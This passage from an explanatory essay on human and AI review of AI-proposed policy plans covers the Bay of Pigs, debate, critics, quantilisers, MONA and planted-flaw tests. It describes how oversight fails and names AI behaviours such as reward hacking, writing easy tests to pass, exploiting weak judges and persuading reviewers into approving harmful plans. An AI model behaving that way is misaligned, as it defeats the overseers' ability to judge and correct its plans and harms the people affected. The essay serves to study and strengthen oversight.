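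In *War and Chance*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2019) describes how people interpreted that phrase. David Gray, the officer who wrote the report, meant it as a warning, in the sense that a C is a fair grade. He later said that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten. McNamara also remembered reading the phrase as a warning. But David Shoup, who sat with the Chiefs as head of the Marine Corps, said afterwards that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

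An invasion with a three in ten chance of success is worth launching only if the benefit of success would be at least 2.3 times the harm of failure. At seven in ten, the benefit need be only 0.43 times the harm. Two people who agreed about what was at stake could therefore reach opposite decisions if one read the phrase as three in ten and the other as seven in ten.

Gray gave his figure to a historian about fifteen years after the invasion failed, so hindsight may have lowered it. A clearer warning also might not have changed the decision. McNamara said he had known the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work but supported it because he expected no better opportunity to overthrow Castro, so his was not a false approval. Kennedy's may have been, but nobody can be sure what he would have decided if the report had given the odds as "three in ten".

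The Chiefs' staff had found the plan's main weakness and listed it first. Even when reviewers further down an organisation do their job well, the leader can miss what they found because it reaches him as a single phrase.

### The plan that replaced it

The Chiefs had evaluated a landing near the town of Trinidad that never took place. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* contains some of the evidence heard by the Cuba Study Group, which Kennedy set up after the invasion to find out what had gone wrong. A meeting on 11 March had set two new conditions to make the invasion look like something Cubans could have done by themselves. The landing had to be less spectacular, and the exiles had to capture an airfield so that their bombers could appear to be flying from Cuba.

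The planners hurriedly looked for another site and chose Zapata, the area around the Bay of Pigs. Officers representing the Chiefs heard about the new options on 14 March, and two days later Kennedy approved a revised Zapata plan but kept the right to cancel it. A witness told the Study Group that the Chiefs had spent about an hour on the alternatives. They had rated Zapata the best of these but still thought Trinidad had the best hope of success. When asked whether anyone had told the president this at the 16 March meeting, the witness replied, "I don't think so."

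So even a precise estimate in the February report would have been for a different operation. Another participant said there had been "no plan—only concepts" in March. The Chiefs' assessment of Zapata didn't mention air strikes, although Gray recalled that they had expected some on the day of the landing. Kennedy later called off air strikes. One participant couldn't believe he would have done so if he had understood how important they were, and the whole group agreed.

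Kennedy had good reasons for wanting a quieter operation, but he changed one part of the plan without knowing how much the rest relied on it. People who edited an AI assistant's plans in He and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake. A minister could do the same by exempting one group of patients from the new referral rules after her analysts had finished their assessment. Even if the exemption were a good idea, the assessment would no longer apply to the plan she signed.

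The pressure on Kennedy also fits Romer and Rosenthal's model. The CIA had told him that after about six months Castro would probably be too strong for a force of exiles to overthrow, so he had to use the brigade soon or disband it. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told the Study Group that Kennedy's advisers had made it very clear that cancelling would lead to "a very unpleasant situation". Cancelling would also have hurt Kennedy politically, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*. Each of these points made the status quo look worse and a doubtful plan easier to accept. They may all have been true, but exaggerating them would also have helped a proposer win approval.

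Kennedy had heard objections to the invasion, though he wondered afterwards why nobody had warned him that it might fail. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, who wrote that he had privately told Kennedy he was against it, though Rusk had an obvious reason to remember his own part favourably. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, also told Kennedy he was against it. But Kennedy wouldn't have learned much about the military odds from the opposition of diplomats and politicians, and he thought he already had the generals' answer.

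### An uprising that nobody could test

The exiles landed on 17 April and surrendered two days later. The State Department's *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* gives a shortage of ammunition as the immediate cause. The plan had provided plenty, but there was evidence that the exiles had wasted it by firing too much, as inexperienced troops often do.

A well-supplied force would still have needed Cubans to join it. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, spent almost six months conducting interviews and reviewing records. He found that the agency's head of planning, Richard Bissell, had assumed the shock of the invasion would set off an uprising, but that the CIA had no intelligence showing that large numbers of Cubans could or would take part (National Security Archive, 2026).

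The evidence given to the Study Group makes the assumption look less careless. One CIA paper estimated that 2,500 to 3,000 people were actively working against Castro and that 20,000 more might support an invasion. The agency also had unfilled requests from its agents for weapons for 8,000 people. But these figures describe how many Cubans opposed the government, not how many would risk their lives on a particular day. A witness thought the exiles would have had to hold their ground for about a week before a big enough rising began. They held out for less than half that time, so the assumption was never properly tested.

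No rehearsal could have shown Kennedy whether Cubans would rise up. The army could have tested other parts of the plan beforehand, for example by watching the exiles practise a landing, just as OpenAI could test GPT-6.1 Astra before deciding to hold it back.

### Would numbers help?

If Gray had written "30 per cent", nobody could have mistaken it for praise. But numerical estimates can also confuse a leader when advisers disagree. In April 2011, Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 per cent, and the agency's deputy director said about 60. Teams assigned to argue the sceptical case went as low as 30 or 40. Obama reportedly said the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion".

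Friedman thinks that leaders can learn to use such estimates. They can start by working out how high the probability has to be to justify acting. If Obama thought the raid worthwhile at anything above 25 per cent, his advisers' disagreement didn't matter. If his threshold was 50 per cent, he needed to find out why the sceptics disagreed with the head of the unit. He ordered the raid and it succeeded, but one success can't show whose estimate was best.

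Many officials think this sort of precision is false. James Mattis, later a US defence secretary, wrote in 2008 that nobody could scientifically predict the outcome of a military action. Friedman replies that if this were strictly true, nobody could say that one plan was more likely to work than another, and debating plans would be pointless. He reports that such estimates carry real information and that stating them explicitly makes decision-makers more cautious about risking lives, drawing on nearly a million geopolitical forecasts and on experiments with hundreds of national security professionals.

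That is a good reason to ask a proposer for probabilities, as long as they cover harm to patients as well as the length of the list.

### What a leader can add

Leaders have relevant knowledge of their own, even when their analysts are better informed overall. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should keep the decisions she already knows a lot about from experience, since she has less need of others' research. For a minister, these include judgements about what the public will tolerate and which of two harms is worse. Her analysts may know how many patients a longer form will deter, but they have no special authority to decide whether a shorter list is worth deterring them.

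Kennedy's demand for a less conspicuous landing was a judgement of this kind. The military planners were trying to win a battle, while Kennedy had to think about how other governments would react if the United States openly invaded its neighbour. Bissell complained to the Study Group that the planners had made unnecessary concessions to keep the American role deniable, when so much about the operation was already common knowledge. He may have been right, but a proposer who cares about one objective will tend to see every other consideration as a concession. A waiting-list optimiser would likewise count the minister's concern for unreferred patients as a concession.

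A leader can also reject the options offered and ask for others. In the referral rules example, the minister accepts 4 only because she has nothing better. If her own officials draft rules at 2, the proposer has to offer something closer to 0 than that. Kennedy used this power in March 1961 and got new options within days, but they were half-finished, and the people best able to judge them spent only an hour on them. Asking for alternatives improves a leader's bargaining position immediately, but checking whether the alternatives work takes as long as checking the original plan did.

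Finally, a leader's approval gives people someone to hold responsible. Some legal scholars discussed by Aghion and Tirole think that courts should hold directors and parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities, since they then have more real control. Voters, however, may blame a minister even for a plan she had no time to read, which gives her a reason to read it or to approve fewer plans. One participant in the Study Group concluded from the Bay of Pigs that the government should run any future operation of this type so that the president would not have to take responsibility for it. A minister who let an AI system's plans go through without her signature would have the same protection, but patients who never got a referral would have nobody to complain to.

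## What would make the review stronger?

An AI system could attack every plan the minister receives and put to her the objections she might not think of herself.

### Two systems arguing before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a formal version called debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. One system would defend the referral plan, and the other could win by pointing out that sick people will drop out of the count. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

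Early experiments with debate, in 2023 and 2024, gave mixed results. Debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when only the debaters could read the source passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this advantage shrank when judges could read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters supplying evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning. A critic of the referral plan could supply figures on untreated patients only if somebody had collected them.

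Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main comparison, each person chose between a true statement and a false one, followed an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Some read a debate with three short turns for each side. Others questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one:

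| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate alone is less impressive than it looks. Those judges started below 50 per cent, so a debate that left them all guessing would have improved their score. Each of the study's five conditions had only about 100 people, so sampling error could move a result by ten points, and 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing. The judges with a single adviser also started higher, so they had less room to improve.

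The votes did better, although they come from a reanalysis that counted each group's answers as one decision. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help, with 63.0 per cent of people right before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. A minister could copy the voting arrangement by asking several officials to read the exchange separately and vote before discussing it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, are less optimistic. They gave 192 people difficult questions that an older model, GPT-4, answered correctly 75 per cent of the time, and told them the model was usually right. A minister's position is closer to this than to having an adviser who is wrong half the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This didn't help overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. Those cases matter most for an approval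 gate, though an aid that made people doubt every answer could produce the same pattern.

In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online, and some also had research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Giving officials more time with a flawed plan could therefore make them surer of it. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment that had encouraging results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, although a minister may keep it longer on questions about her own voters and hospitals.

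### AI judges and widening gaps

If there are too many plans for people to judge, a trusted but weaker AI system might judge some of the debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Elasky and colleagues suggest why the results vary. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where the judge's rate of endorsing wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and it rejected right ones about as often as before. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic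 was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony to summarise.

One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this applies to plans, a minister needs one good objection and an official who investigates it, rather than a long transcript. If the objection is that the new form would leave sick people at home, the official should count them in a trial district rather than report that advisers disagree. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and a computer could check the answers to all the problems.

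*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. With one pair of advisers, the weakest AI judge did 6.3 per cent better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did 2.8 and 3.7 per cent worse. An inexperienced official may find a consensus easier to follow, but if both advisers settle on the same mistake, the official loses the warning that a disagreement would have given.

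Debate can also shape the proposer during training by making it defend its answers against a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares this with ordinary training on another AI system's ratings. Models trained through debate did less reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit a weak judge.

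All these methods get harder as the gap in ability between the proposer and its supervisor grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. Engels and colleagues had AI systems of different strengths play four games that represent kinds of supervision, and used the results to estimate how often a supervisor would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability. The estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for the other three games. All four figures are lower for stronger systems.

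Those estimates already allow for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, and three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time all succeed only 51 per cent of the time. The debate figure may also be too high, since it comes from general-knowledge questions and assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other.

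### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A critic can have good reason to reject a conclusion and still lose the debate. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number isn't prime but may be unable to find its factors. A dishonest debater could insist that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell the judge which.

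*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. In its version of debate, the critic gives a probability for each claim instead of having to name the false one, and the proposer has to dispute those probabilities. If the proposer can't tell which claim is false either, it has no good way to show that the critic's estimates are wrong, so it gains nothing by making the flaw hard to find.

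Suppose a plan rests on 200 claims and the critic knows that exactly one is false. It can give each claim a probability of 99.5 per cent. A minister who treated the claims as independent would calculate a 37 per cent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) that all of them hold, and would probably refuse the plan. The formal guarantee is more subtle and requires arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities are slightly wrong.

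The true chance in that example is zero, because the claims are not independent. Bowkis and colleagues think existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain claims that depend on one another. A health plan contains many such claims, since its predictions about doctors, patients and emergency departments may all rest on one guess about how people respond to paperwork. Bowkis and colleagues add that when a fuzzy task is split up, some of the parts are fuzzy too. For example, somebody still has to judge how well the results of a trial in one city apply to the rest of the country. Splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is so.

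### When critic and proposer share a blind spot

Developers may want to build the critic from the same model as the proposer. Suppose such a critic can't detect half of the flaws in the proposer's plans, because it had the same training, and reports 80 per cent of the rest. It finds 40 per cent of all flaws. Adding a second copy raises this only to 48 per cent, even if each copy misses detectable flaws independently of the other. Adding a different model that is equally good, but has unrelated blind spots, raises it to 64 per cent.

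Carro and colleagues found some support for mixing models when they had panels of AI judges discuss a debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, minority judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8 per cent) than a correct one (11.1 per cent). The judges in the mixed panels were also told to play people of different backgrounds, which may explain part of the difference.

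Different companies' models learn from much of the same text and from similar human ratings. If none of the raters thought of patients who never reach a waiting list, an AI critic from another company could miss them too. The minister can ask people who wouldn't miss them, such as family doctors and patients' groups. Their objections would be worth having even if an AI critic were much better on average.

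### Prompts that make reviewers think

Some researchers try to change how people read a plan instead of adding another reader. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think before they can continue, such as a checklist a surgeon must complete before operating. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on AI-written plans, with 214 people and five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft based on it, and had to say whether these were ready to use. Three of the five plans each contained one planted error.

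Before giving a final verdict, one group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another group had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who imagined a step failing accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively.

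A second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan accurately. The order of all four groups was also the reverse of that in the raw figures, and people did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, instead of worse. The researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round in this analysis, in which case it would support the assumptions exercise. Until somebody clears this up, the experiment is weak evidence that either exercise is better than none.

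The exercises at least added little work, since overall mental effort didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as more helpful than either alone, but it didn't measurably improve accuracy, so reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which exercise to adopt.

The design also had a weakness that a government could easily repeat. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the lists of assumptions that participants could choose from, although they could add their own. A system that leaves unreferred patients out of its plan may leave them out of its list of assumptions too. Officials could avoid this by writing their own questions before they see any plan. For example, "What happens to a person whom this measure turns away?" would suit many health policies and leads directly to the flaw in the referral plan.

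### Fewer requests and a separate forecast

Reviewers may also do better if fewer decisions reach them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a person who approves or refuses a coding agent's actions. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then tires. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, a reviewer who has handled 65 requests catches only one dangerous action in five. An automated filter scores the risk of each action and decides which ones to send to the reviewer. Turan applied the model to 125 actions, most of them chosen because they were hard to classify:

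| Requests before fatigue (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the filter sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The conclusion that more review can make a system less safe follows directly from the assumption about reviewer fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. Nobody measured human reviewers, and the best share to review would differ for people who tire more slowly or make mistakes from the start. The high miss rates are partly due to a weak filter and a difficult set of actions.

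The idea is still useful for a department that receives hundreds of small proposals, but it moves part of the decision to whoever designs the filter. A filter that looks for dramatic measures would send a hospital closure to the minister but let the referral plan through without review, because the plan only changes a form. Sorting proposals by the number of people they affect would be safer than sorting them by how alarming they look.

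Reviewers need to see what a proposal will do as well as what its author says about it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI approvers caught 30 per cent of attacks when they saw the agent's description of an action, and 98 per cent when they saw the action's actual effects instead. The experiment included no human approvers.

Software can read the effect of a payment from the instruction, but not the effects of a change in referral rules, which depend on what thousands of people decide to do. The nearest equivalent is a forecast that the proposer doesn't control. A department could have its own analysts fill in the same table for every health plan, with rows for emergency admissions, deaths and people who sought care without getting it. A fixed table prevents the proposer from choosing which results to mention. But the analysts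 can only forecast what their model includes, so someone has to keep adding rows as new kinds of harm come to light.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

None of these aids changes how the proposer searches. If it still looks for the highest-scoring plan, it may keep finding rare plans that get past whatever checks the department has added. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a weaker kind of search, which she called a quantiliser.

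A quantiliser starts from a source of ordinary plans, such as those that experienced officials would write. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random. Plans that were common in the source stay proportionately common among those it keeps. If an ordinary process would produce some plan with probability p, the quantiliser picks it with probability p/q at most. The same limit therefore applies to expected harm, as long as harm is never negative:

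expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ expected harm from ordinary plans ÷ q

With q = 0.01, a disastrous plan that makes up one in a million ordinary plans has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen. An optimiser has no such limit and will choose the disastrous plan every time if that plan scores highest and the search finds it.

Quantilising would also protect an approval gate. Suppose one ordinary plan in 100,000 is harmful but persuasive enough for ministers to approve it. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would propose such a plan at most one time in 1,000, even if its score rewarded persuasiveness. A proposer that modelled the reviewers and searched long enough would propose one almost every time.

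Choosing at random from the top 1 per cent gives a worse plan on average when nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example, where a plan's rating was the sum of its true value and an equally variable error, such a choice would have an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the best-rated of a million plans. The risk also accumulates with repeated use, so a department that made 100 such choices a year would face up to a 1 per cent annual chance of picking a one-in-a-million disaster.

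For the waiting list, the more serious objection is that the limit depends on harmful plans being rare in the source. If one ordinary plan in 100 tightens the referral rules, and those plans score best, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will pick one of them every time. Governments have tightened referral rules often enough for this to be realistic. Quantilisers therefore do little about a common mistake that scores well, though they do protect people from strange plans that hardly anyone would write.

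A department would also need a trustworthy source of plans. Officials can't write a million of them, and a language model that imitates officials may write disastrous plans more often than officials would.

### Rewarding what reviewers can foresee

Another way to weaken the search is to change what the proposer learns from. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the earlier steps that led to a good result. Suppose the proposer suggests a longer form in January, officials see no harm in it, and the list is shorter in December. Training then makes the proposer more likely to suggest longer forms, whether or not anybody understands why the list got shorter.

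MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes that connection. An overseer rates each step when the system proposes it, and the rating can include any benefit the overseer expects later. The actual later result adds nothing to the reward for that step. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose point the overseer can see. Training doesn't reward it for learning a preparatory step that looks harmless and helps it later in a way people didn't foresee.

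In one of the researchers' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its program could pass. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests didn't depend on whether the program later passed them, and the model didn't learn to write easy ones.

MONA also gives up some good plans. If opening theatres at weekends works much better than officials expect, the system won't learn this from the result. People would have to notice the success and raise their ratings. That is a reasonable sacrifice where an unexpected success might be a trick, but it would frustrate a government that wanted the system for its ability to plan further ahead than officials can.

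If officials never think of the missing patients, they will rate the longer referral form highly in January, and MONA will train the system to propose it. MONA prevents training from finding flaws through delayed results, but it relies entirely on approval given in advance, so all the problems of selecting plans for approval remain, including plans that mislead people with true statements. It would therefore work best alongside something that improves the ratings, such as a critic that doesn't share the proposer's blind spots.

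### Introducing a plan in stages

People can also limit the damage from a false approval by approving less at a time. Suppose the harm from the referral plan takes nine months to show up in any statistics. If the whole country adopts the new form at once, it will keep 18,000 people off the list in that time. If districts with 2 per cent of the population go first, the figure is 360. If the government starts with those districts but doubles the share of the population covered every three months, the figure is 840, so expanding before the harm is visible gives up some of the protection.

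The early districts need a comparison group, so the government could draw lots to decide which districts start first and compare them with those still waiting. It should also decide in advance what result will stop the expansion, using a measure that isn't part of the proposer's objective. For example, the rules could lapse automatically if specialists find that more than 5 per cent of unreferred patients needed hospital care. Without such a rule, ministers who have already announced a success will be tempted to explain away bad figures.

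Carrying out a plan in stages works badly for harms that are rare, slow or irreversible, as the earlier district trial example showed. It can also mislead when scale changes people's behaviour. If one district adopts the form, its doctors may send urgent cases to a hospital across the boundary. They can't do that once every district uses the form, so the pilot will look safer than the national scheme.

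A pilot in which an AI system runs things, rather than only writing a plan, also may not show how the system would behave at a larger scale. A system that behaves well while it controls appointments in one clinic may face quite different opportunities when it controls a national budget, and nobody could safely give it the budget just to find out how it behaves.

Each stage also produces data, and someone has to decide whether to retrain the proposer on it. If developers retrain it on each district's waiting list, it gets repeated chances to learn how to shorten the list without helping patients. They could first share the results with reviewers and change the objective.

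### The record of similar plans

Reviewers can correct a forecast without understanding what is wrong with it if they know how similar forecasts turned out, a method called reference-class forecasting. Rail projects in the study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues cost 45 per cent more than forecast on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. A government considering a railway forecast to cost £1 billion should therefore expect to pay about £1.45 billion. For an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget, it should set aside about £1.77 billion, assuming overruns follow a bell curve (45 + 0.84 × 38 ≈ 77).

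The method can also expose an omission. Suppose the minister asks about every previous scheme that made referrals harder, and finds that on average 30 per cent of the patients turned away had needed hospital care. She would then expect the new plan to keep about 7,200 people who need hospital care off the list. She could make this estimate without working out how doctors respond to forms, and the proposer's description of its plan wouldn't affect it.

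Comparing a plan with earlier schemes works only if someone measured the harm those schemes did. If previous governments also judged success by the number of names, their records will show a series of successes. A proposer can also always dispute the comparison by saying that its plan is a new kind of reform to which the old figures don't apply, and if the plan really is new, the proposer may be right. An independent office could reduce such disputes by choosing the comparison before it sees the proposer's forecast.

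A department that uses one AI system repeatedly can build a more relevant record by comparing each of the system's forecasts with what happened. If the forecasts were usually too optimistic, a minister could discount later ones. But the results of a few dozen modest plans would be weak evidence about a much more ambitious one, and the department would have to start a new record whenever a new model replaced the old one.

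### Testing the gate with known flaws

A department that adopts any of these remedies can't tell from refusals alone whether it works. The most direct test is to mix plans with known flaws into the ones reviewers normally receive, as the *BMJ* researchers did with papers and Anthropic did with commands, and count how many of the flawed plans they approve. The department also needs a safeguard that stops anyone from carrying out a planted plan after approval.

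If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted flaws, their detection rate is 75 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Even if they catch all 30 of 30, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent. Because a precise estimate takes many plans, the test suits a team that handles hundreds of proposals. A minister who sees one plan a month would have to read fake ones for years before the estimate was precise enough to be useful, but her analysts could take the test on old plans that she never sees.

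Reviewers should also receive sound plans in the same test, because a team that refuses everything will catch every planted flaw. They shouldn't know which plans are part of the test, since a team that becomes suspicious only while being tested will also catch the flaws.

A model that is good at explaining failures afterwards may be poor at preventing them. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), models examined the work of AI agents that made honest mistakes in a simulated online shop. In one task, the models knew that an agent had failed and had to find a single change that would have put things right. In the other, they watched the work as it happened, without knowing whether it would fail, and could step in once, before an irreversible action such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at the first task but the worst of five models at the second. Five models are too few to show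 that the two skills are generally unrelated, but the result is a good reason not to choose a critic for its skill at explaining past failures.

A planted flaw is also one that somebody already knows about. If a proposer's training has removed the flaws that reviewers usually notice, reviewers will do worse on its real plans than on the test. A department can make the test harder by using flaws from plans that earlier reviewers regretted approving. The test will probably still overestimate how well reviewers do, so it is more useful for comparing two ways of reviewing than for estimating how many bad plans get through. If officials catch 40 per cent of planted flaws alone and 60 per cent with a critic, the critic is probably worth having, even if both figures would be lower for real plans.

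The test can train reviewers as well as assess them. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed many more silent defects once they had seen what they had missed, and a planted flaw gives officials that kind of feedback within days instead of years. The department should keep the results away from the proposer, because if they entered its training data, they could teach the system which flaws reviewers are likely to miss.
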